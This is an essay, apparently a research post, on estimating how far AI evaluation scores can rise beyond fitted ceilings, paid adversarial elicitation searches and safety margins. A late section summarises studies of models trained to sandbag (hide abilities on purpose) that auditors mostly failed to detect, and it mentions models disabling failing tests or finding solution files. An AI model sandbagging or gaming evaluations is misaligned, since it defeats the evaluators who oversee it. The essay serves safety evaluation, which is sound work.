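∫ f(x) F(x)^n dx = 1/(n + 1)

In this formula, f(x) is the probability density of the new value at x, and F(x)^n is the chance that all n earlier values lie below x. The result doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, as long as it is continuous, which rules out ties.

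The rule works well for weather. In *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, Glick counted record highs and lows in 65 years of monthly rainfall in Vancouver, reading each series forwards and backwards. Theory predicts 4.76 records per series, and the average over 48 series was 4.77. Records quickly become rare, and even a thousand observations would contain only about 7.5 on average.

The 1/(n + 1) chance is an average over everything that might have happened so far. If the best technique already found is unusually good, the next one is less likely to beat it. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows that after many draws the actual chance is about 1/n times an exponentially distributed random number with mean 1. After 20 techniques the average chance is about 5%, but in a fifth of cases the actual chance is below 0.5% or above 11.5%.

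Economists use the same rule to study research. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, tried to explain why the number of patents stayed roughly flat while the number of researchers grew. According to the published version, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997), American research employment grew sixfold over four decades. In the model, ideas arrive as a Poisson process, and an idea is patented only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. The Ith idea has a 1/I probability of beating all the earlier ones, so each patent takes more and more research.

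For any one product, the rate of new records is the current research effort divided by all the effort so far. If effort stays constant, the rate after t years is about 1/t a year, so records become rarer. If effort grows by a fixed percentage each year, the rate settles at a constant. Effort that doubles every year gives about 0.69 records a year, almost the 0.7 assumed above, and 10% annual growth gives roughly one record a decade. An evaluator can therefore check a value of λ against the growth in the number of people and agents looking for new techniques.

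The rule can't be used to predict the size of the next record, which depends on the tail of the distribution. Kortum needed a Pareto tail to get steady productivity growth. If the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x² in the tail, a quarter of new records at least double the old one, however high it is. This could describe a time horizon for a while, but not a percentage score, which can't exceed 100%.

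Directed research breaks the assumptions behind the record model. In Kortum's model, researchers can't choose which product to work on, the distribution of undiscovered ideas never changes, and one discovery doesn't help with the next. Kortum calls the first assumption strong and leaves relaxing the others to later work. People looking for elicitation techniques read each other's papers, study why agents fail, and choose the benchmarks with the most room for improvement. Glick describes a similar failure in athletics, where records fall far more often than the record model predicts because recruiting and training have intensified.

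Wergen discusses models in which the average of the distribution rises with each draw. Suppose ceilings follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped with a longer upper tail, and the average rises by 0.16 standard deviations with each new technique. The chance that the next technique beats all 50 earlier ones is then 18%, compared with 2% if the average stayed fixed, and it never falls below 18% however many more techniques people try.

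Counting records could in principle reveal such a rise, but short histories can't settle it. Of the seven successive AlphaCode scores described earlier, four set a new record. A random order would give 2.6 records on average, and four or more about 18% of the time. The AlphaCode order wasn't random, though, because each version was built on the last. Published histories are also biased, because researchers rarely write up a technique that failed to beat the best result. The n in the formula should include those failures, and omitting them makes the next record look more likely than it is.

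### Estimating what nobody has found yet

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a search remains instead of assuming a distribution. The search is for "units", short pieces of text such as "no filler words" that improve a model's results when added to a prompt. The units come from web pages, a language model's suggestions and the output of a separate program that optimises prompts.

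To estimate how many units they have missed, they use capture-recapture, which ecologists developed to count animals. If most of the units in a new sample have turned up before, few are left to find. If most are new, many remain. The formula they used is

N = S + f1(f1 − 1) / (2(f2 + 1))

S is the number of different units found, f1 is the number found exactly once, and f2 is the number found exactly twice. If 100 different units have been found, 40 of them once and 20 twice, the estimated total is 137, so about 37 remain undiscovered. The estimate tends to be too low, and statisticians treat it as a lower bound.

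Next they estimated how much the missing units would change the score. They added units to the prompt in order of usefulness, recorded the score after each addition, and fitted a curve. They backtested this by fitting only the early points and predicting the later ones. On six benchmarks, with scores from 0 to 1, the median error was about 0.02 for predictions four to eight units ahead. For nine or more units ahead, it was 0.029 for a power law that levels off and 0.043 for a saturating exponential. But the errors had a heavy tail, and one exponential fitted to five points missed by 2.1, more than twice the full range of scores.

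Putting a ceiling on the best possible prompt also requires an estimate of how valuable the rarest units could be. Spangher and colleagues tried to fit the upper tail directly but gave up, because on every benchmark the fitted limit was the highest score they had already seen. On four of five benchmarks, units that turned up once were worth more than units that turned up at least three times. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, units seen once had an average value of 0.027, compared with 0.004 for those seen at least three times. A curve that assumes each further unit adds less than the last will therefore underestimate the value of the missing units.

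The count depends heavily on which model does the searching. For one benchmark, the estimated total was 337 units when a small model, Qwen3-8B, suggested them, and 1,061 when a leading model did. Leaving out one sampling run at a time gave Qwen3-8B estimates ranging from 159 to 498. The count also depends on the rule for treating two phrases as the same unit. With strict matching, nearly every phrase was unique, and the number of units appeared unlimited.

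Spangher and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their ceiling describes what continued sampling by the same process would find and is "never a bound over all prompts". Techniques also involve more than prompts, so sampling more prompt phrases would not have turned up a debugger or the compaction of long conversations. Capture-recapture can show that people have nearly exhausted one kind of search, but the next technique may come from a different kind.

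### The Lindy rule as a default

A forecaster with no count of techniques may fall back on the Lindy rule, by which a trend that has lasted for some time should last about as long again. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends it for trends that nobody understands. If a trend has lasted a years, the chance that it ends within the next t years is

t/(a + t)

The post counts AI scaling from 2019 and estimates that it will last about seven more years, with a 22% (2/9) chance of ending within two. Seven years is the median. The distribution's mean is infinite, so the rule can't literally hold "on average".

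This is the record formula with years in place of techniques. It also follows from the gamma model. If no technique has arrived in S years, and the forecaster starts with every rate equally plausible, then a = 1 and b = S, and the chance of an arrival within T years is T/(S + T). The Lindy rule is therefore an arrival model with almost no data. Once the evaluator has recorded several arrivals, the gamma model makes better use of them.

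The rule's results also depend on what the forecaster applies it to. It gives a two-thirds chance that a ceiling that has stood for three months will fall within the next six months, but only a one-in-seven chance if the ceiling has stood for three years. For AI progress as a whole, it predicts that people will keep overturning ceilings. The starting date also matters. The post mentions 2017 as an alternative to 2019, which would reduce the 22% to 18%.

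Sandberg and colleagues discuss a related principle proposed by the astrophysicist Richard Gott, which assumes that the present is a random moment in the life of whatever the forecaster is studying. They cautiously accept it for estimating when an S-curve will reach its midpoint, if the starting date is known, and cite critical assessments by Carlton Caves. They reject it for estimating the ceiling, because an S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top.

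Evaluators fit ceilings when a curve has just begun to flatten, so the timing of the fit isn't random either. A flattening curve also often draws attention to new techniques. The Lindy rule is a reasonable check on a forecaster who is certain that a plateau will last or is about to end, but it is a poor basis for a safety threshold.

### Adjusting the forecast once a technique arrives

Once other people have tried a new technique, an evaluator can add its measured effect to the forecast, as Hendry and Mizon suggest. Wang and Eck's software does this after a known shock whose effect on the series of interest is not yet visible. It estimates the effect of comparable shocks on other series, called donors, and adds a weighted average to the old forecast:

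adjusted forecast = old forecast + (w1 × α1 + w2 × α2 + …)

Each α is the effect on one donor, and each w is that donor's weight. By default the weights are positive and add up to one, and the software chooses them so that the donors together resemble the target before the shock.

Suppose a new agent program raised the scores of three other models by 4, 10 and 22 points. If the model under test most resembles the third, the weights might be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The adjustment is then 16.6 points, which raises a forecast of 40% to 57%. Equal weights would raise it to 52%. The choice of weights mattered even more in one of Wang and Eck's financial examples, where the forecast was 39.1 without an adjustment, 39.8 with matched donors and 44.7 with equal weights.

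The weighted average estimates the typical effect of a shock, which may differ from the effect on this particular target. A gain of 22 points, like the third model's, would take the score to 62% and past the threshold, so a safety evaluator should report the spread of the donors' gains as well as the average. In addition, the mathematical results showing that donors can reduce forecast error are for a simpler type of model than most of those the software offers.

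An evaluator who has run the new technique at a few budgets can also use an intercept correction, which raises the whole forecast by the size of the latest error. If the first new score is 12 points above the old curve, every later forecast goes up by 12 points. Wang and Eck note that this reduces bias but can make forecasts more variable, since it carries the noise in the latest score forward. It also assumes that the new curve has the same shape as the old one, which is often untrue of new techniques.

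### Testing the assumptions

A single forecast from these models only reflects the forecaster's own assumptions, since technique 1's scores can't show whether λ is 0.7 or 1.4. But the same model makes forecasts for many benchmarks, and later results can show whether its probabilities were realistic.

Held-out scoring tests forecasts on past data. For each of a series of past dates, the evaluator hides everything published afterwards, makes a forecast for each benchmark and compares it with what happened. The evaluator should hide whole techniques, because removing scores at random leaves some results from the new technique in the data and makes the test far too easy.

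The logarithmic score is a suitable measure. For each forecast it takes the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and a higher total is better. Suppose that new techniques pass the threshold in 9 of 50 past cases:

| Forecast probability each time | Total score |
|---|---|
| 0.1%, from the old technique's fit alone | −62.2 |
| 18% | −23.6 |
| 34% | −26.7 |

The forecaster who ignored new techniques does far worse than the other two. The difference between 18% and 34% is smaller, but the results were still about 24 times as probable under the 18% forecast as under the 34% one. With only ten cases, two of which passed, they would have been 1.6 times as probable. If one technique caused several of the passes, the cases are not independent and the evidence is weaker than these ratios suggest.

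Spangher and colleagues show how such a test can expose a bad ceiling. A ceiling meant to hold 95% of the time should fail in 5% of checks, but later scores exceeded their basic fitted ceiling in 27%. The median error of 0.02 did not reveal this problem because it counts errors in both directions equally. The researchers then required the ceiling to be at least as high as the best score so far, ruled out falling curves and used at least eight points for each fit. Failures dropped to 2.4% for predictions up to eight units ahead, but remained at 8.9% on one benchmark. On five of the six benchmarks, however, the corrected ceiling was just the best score already observed. It passed the test because later units from the same search added little, and the test included no new kind of technique.

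Monitoring scores after publication continues the test of the forecast. If an evaluator publishes 20 upper limits, each with a 5% chance of being exceeded, about one should be exceeded. If the benchmarks were independent, four or more would be exceeded by chance less than 2% of the time, so seeing that many would be a strong reason to raise λ, q or both. Even one verified score above a limit should lead to an immediate new forecast for that model.

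New techniques also change the estimated arrival rate before any of them passes the threshold. Suppose three techniques arrived in the past five years and two more appear in the next six months. The mean rate rises from 0.7 to 1.0 a year, and the chance of passing 60% in the following six months rises from 18% to 25% if q stays the same. A period with no new techniques should lower the estimated rate only if people were looking for them.

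## Paying a team to beat the forecast ceiling

An evaluator can make sure that people look for new techniques by paying them to do it. Under an *adversarial elicitation budget*, part of the evaluation money goes to people who had no part in fitting the curve, and they earn more if they beat its ceiling with any technique. In the earlier invented example, with a ceiling of 40% and a danger threshold of 60%, running technique 1 a hundred times as often left the chance of passing the threshold at 18%. The money for those extra runs could have paid for a search for technique 2.

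The searchers should not be the forecasters. Forecasters have usually already tested the best technique they know, and they would rather their forecast held.

### Designing the search

The evaluator publishes the forecast before the search begins. The forecast should state the ceiling and its interval, the technique and range of effort it covers, and the score that will count as beating it. Otherwise someone can refit the curve after a high score comes in, or claim that the forecast already covered the winning technique. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives similar advice for evaluations in general. It advises evaluators to write down, review and approve their experiments, and even draft the results report, before they start setting up the model for testing.

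The evaluator also has to fix the budget and the stopping rule in advance. The budget might be 20 attempts, each with two weeks of one person's time and a set number of tokens. Without these limits, the evaluator might keep paying until an attempt succeeds and learn little about how hard the ceiling was to beat, or stop when the failures look convincing and present five failures as if they were twenty. If an early attempt succeeds, the remaining attempts are still worth paying for, because a safety decision depends on how far the score can rise.

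When nobody knows which approach will work, trying several is more likely to beat the ceiling than repeating one. Suppose there are ten kinds of approach, such as new tools, a different agent program or light training. Only one kind can beat the ceiling, and each attempt of that kind works half the time. Twenty attempts of one randomly chosen kind have a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, while two attempts of each kind have a 75% chance. To encourage variety, an evaluator can assign different kinds of approach to different teams, or pay a bonus for a success with an approach that nobody else tried.

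Teams need tasks to practise on, but the evaluator has to test them on tasks they have never seen. The network suggests splitting a benchmark into two to five items for early exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. It counts reporting results on the tuning tasks among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The suggested split is a rule of thumb and can leave too few tasks for the final test. With a 200-task benchmark, the final test would have about 50 tasks, so a score near 40% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

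With many teams, one may win by luck. On 100 final tasks, the standard error is about 5 points. If 20 techniques all have a true score of 40% and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 49% on average. To keep the chance of a false win near 5%, the evaluator would have to require a score of about 54% on 100 tasks, or about 44% on 1,000. If the teams instead use the tuning tasks to choose a single finalist, the required score on 100 final tasks falls to about 48%, but they may choose the wrong finalist.

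A cash prize for high scores also rewards shortcuts. The network warns that models may search for the answers online, switch off failing tests or find solution files left in the test environment. Someone outside the winning team should therefore read the records of its runs before the evaluator pays.

Finally, the teams report their failures. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, describes a checklist that covers much of this design. The institute's researchers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data out of tuning. They check for serious faults, such as an agent using its tools wrongly, and try prompting techniques that might improve the score. They then report positive and negative results in a common format so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. Forecasters can also use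 the negative results to count the unsuccessful techniques that published histories leave out.

AISI wrote the protocol to make its own experiments more rigorous and comparable. An adversarial budget adds outsiders who are rewarded for proving a published number wrong.

### What a failed search proves

Suppose that each attempt independently has the same chance p of beating the ceiling. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

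p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 attempts this is 13.9%. Once n is larger than about 20, 3/n is a good approximation.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A 14% success rate is high enough to matter when many people are trying, and users of a widely used model will make far more attempts than any evaluator can pay for. If the true rate were at the bound, another 20 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. The true rate is probably lower, but starting from the Jeffreys prior used earlier, the chance of at least one success is still about 29% in the next 20 attempts and about 59% in the next 100.

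The bound also assumes the attempts are independent. If four teams each try five variations on a single idea, and each team's variations succeed or fail together, the 20 failures count as only four, and the bound rises to 53%. People who read the same papers tend to have the same ideas. An evaluator can run many attempts cheaply by giving the search to AI agents, but copies of one model are likely to repeat each other even more than people do.

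A small final test weakens the result further. With 100 tasks and a bar of 54%, a technique with a true score of 50% would usually miss the bar. The failed search would then rule out only large gains.

The better the searchers are, the more their failures should reassure an evaluator. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 20% chance that a competent team could already get the model above 60%. If such a technique exists and each attempt has a 10% chance of finding it, all 20 attempts would miss it 12% of the time. Twenty failures then lower the evaluator's estimate from 20% to 3%. If each attempt has only a 2% chance of finding it, all 20 would miss it two thirds of the time, and the estimate falls only to 14%.

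The bound describes attempts by similar teams with similar budgets and the knowledge available at the time, so it doesn't cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. Twenty teams might all have failed to improve GPT-4's mathematics in early 2024, and that would not have ruled out the reasoning models that arrived that autumn. In an arrival model, a failed search lowers the estimated rate of new techniques, but not to zero.

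### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can test how well a team finds hidden abilities by hiding one in a model and asking the team to recover it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers knew the score with the password, so they could measure how much of the hidden performance each technique recovered. If a model scores 20% when locked and 60% with the password, a technique that gets 50% without the password has recovered three quarters of the gap.

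Further training on good examples worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance. On a multiple-choice test, it took a few hundred. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models locked afterwards, but training eventually unlocked them too.

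The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than that model but often far below its own hidden level, no matter how many examples it was given. This is a problem for evaluators, since people may be unable to write good examples of a skill that exceeds human ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training the locked model by rewarding correct answers, without giving it good examples. This recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining errors in code, provided the locked model was right often enough to earn rewards. On mathematics, the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely found a correct answer to learn from.

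A harder test, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), set one team against another under time pressure. The first team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (deliberately underperformed), and gave some of the five odd habits as distractions. The second team had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks.

In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one with hidden abilities and wrongly flagging all three without them. Changing the prompt was an unreliable test, because even unrelated prompts sometimes raised the scores of models without hidden abilities. In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

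Recovering the hidden abilities was easier than identifying the models that had them. Training on a single correct example from the same task restored the full performance of both models. For one of them, Taylor and colleagues found this out only after the game. That model hid its ability on hacking tasks that required tools, and the team had run out of time to set up training for them. An evaluator who treated the team's work as a thorough search would have missed a technique that worked.

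The same training also raised the scores of models that hid nothing, in one case by 10 points on a set of science questions. On the hacking tasks, it raised the hidden-ability model's score by about 35 points, compared with only 13 from the password. These extra gains mislead someone trying to detect deliberate underperformance, but they count as success for someone trying to beat a ceiling, who wants to know how high the score can go. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate a reliable success rate.

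Success rates also vary widely between settings. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes tests in which one language model, the auditor, had to guess a fact that another was concealing. When the auditor worked from direct questions, some techniques succeeded very often in two of the settings, but every technique was largely ineffective in another, where the concealed fact was a word that the model gave hints about.

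Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that earlier hidden abilities were so easy to recover that success with them is weak evidence about harder cases.

An evaluator could still use such a test to calibrate a paid team, by including a model with a known hidden ability among those the team has to improve. If the team fails to recover that ability, its failures on the other models are only weak evidence that they can't be improved. Recovering it is a minimum requirement. As Greenblatt and colleagues point out, password-locked models test whether a technique can recover what the right prompt would have revealed. They don't test whether a team would think of a new tool or agent program, the kind of change that has pushed scores past some of the ceilings described earlier.

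### Cost and short-lived models

Twenty attempts of two weeks each take about 1,600 hours, which is most of one person's working year. Running all 20 techniques on 100 tasks, with 10 million tokens per task, also takes 20 billion tokens. The network acknowledges that outside evaluators often have few resources, and says it is an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations are good practice.

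Teams can save money by dropping techniques that do poorly in a short trial, but this may eliminate the eventual winner. The ScaleRL experiments showed that a technique with a higher ceiling can start out worse. A safer way to save money is to use small early runs to catch bugs, as the network suggests, and to test every working technique at least once at a large budget.

Companies have little commercial reason to pay for such a search. A base model lasts a little under a year before its developer replaces it, and the leading version built on it lasts only a few months. Training the next model usually brings a larger improvement than getting better performance from the current one. People's goals change quickly too. In 2023 and 2024 they mostly wanted better chatbots, and by 2025 much of the work had moved to coding agents.

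Thousands of researchers spent years adapting ResNet-50, an image-recognition network from 2015, and BERT, a language model from 2018, to new tasks. No recent leading model has received comparable effort, so a flat returns curve for one of them usually reflects a few months of work by a few teams. If companies stopped training new models, many more people would work on eliciting better performance from existing ones, and they might beat ceilings that had held until then.

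A team's work can remain useful after a model is replaced, which weakens the objection that models are short-lived. A better agent program can often be used on the next model, so part of the money spent finding it still has value. Models with downloadable weights also remain available after their developers move on, so people can keep looking for ways to improve them.

Deciding how much effort is enough is harder. Google DeepMind's researchers left this question open in 2025, but an evaluator can match the budget to a particular actor. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing. A 1,600-hour search may be a fair test of what a small criminal group could do in six months but a poor test of what a state could do. Publishing the budget with the result lets readers judge which actors the result applies to.

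If the team succeeds on a dangerous task, it has found a better way to misuse the model. The evaluator can limit this risk by publishing the score and keeping the technique private.

### Margins and retests

A company has to allow for techniques the paid team could not find. It can keep a *safety margin*, requiring stronger safeguards when the best score comes within a set distance of the danger threshold. Suppose the team raises the score from 40% to 46%, which is 14 points below a threshold of 60%. With a 10-point margin, the company could release the model with its existing safeguards, but with a 15-point margin it would need stronger ones.

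An arrival model can help estimate how large the margin should be. In the earlier example with three arrivals in five years, the best ceiling had a 5% chance of exceeding 83% within six months. A margin with a 5% chance of failing would therefore be 43 points. With a threshold of 60%, any model that scored above 17% would then need stronger safeguards, which few companies would accept.

Retesting more often makes the margin practical. Under the same assumptions, it falls to 35 points if the company retests every three months, and to about 6 points if it retests every month, because a new technique is unlikely to arrive in any given month. But the smaller margin is enough only if the retests include new techniques soon after they appear and the company can restrict access or add safeguards in time. It can't do this for a model whose weights people have already downloaded, so that model's margin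 has to cover the whole period in which people will use it.

A company can also set a *retest trigger*, an event that requires a new assessment before the scheduled date. The event could be a score above the published ceiling, a large gain from a new technique on a similar model, or a change in what users can do with the model.

Current company frameworks contain parts of this system, mostly without numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI tests with the best agent programs available, says it includes the remaining uncertainty in its assessments, and promises to watch for new techniques and reassess "as needed". Letting users train a model further, or releasing its weights, can require a new assessment. If outsiders build a better agent program for an unchanged model, OpenAI decides whether to retest.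 Its rules for measuring capabilities set no numerical margin and no fixed date for retesting.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a company can act before the evidence is complete. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", the highest capability level in its framework, for cybersecurity. On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. A rule requiring a confirmed result would have delayed action by more than three weeks. Between the two announcements, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

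An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described a margin in words. It allowed the company to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026. In the July 2026 version, it writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, which can include evidence from a paid search but does not have to.

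A forecast alone can trigger stronger measures under one of Anthropic's thresholds, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company can treat the threshold as met should it "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress, provided that automated research is a plausible main cause. But the forecast is about progress across successive models, so it would not warn of a new technique that gets more out of an old model.

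The alert thresholds in Google's framework, which allow for gains before the next assessment, come closest to a safety margin.

The European Union's code of practice ties the quality of the search to the state of the art, so the required effort should rise as techniques improve. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix also requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid within and outside the test. A company that reports only a fitted ceiling would struggle to show that its result holds outside the test if users can choose a different technique.
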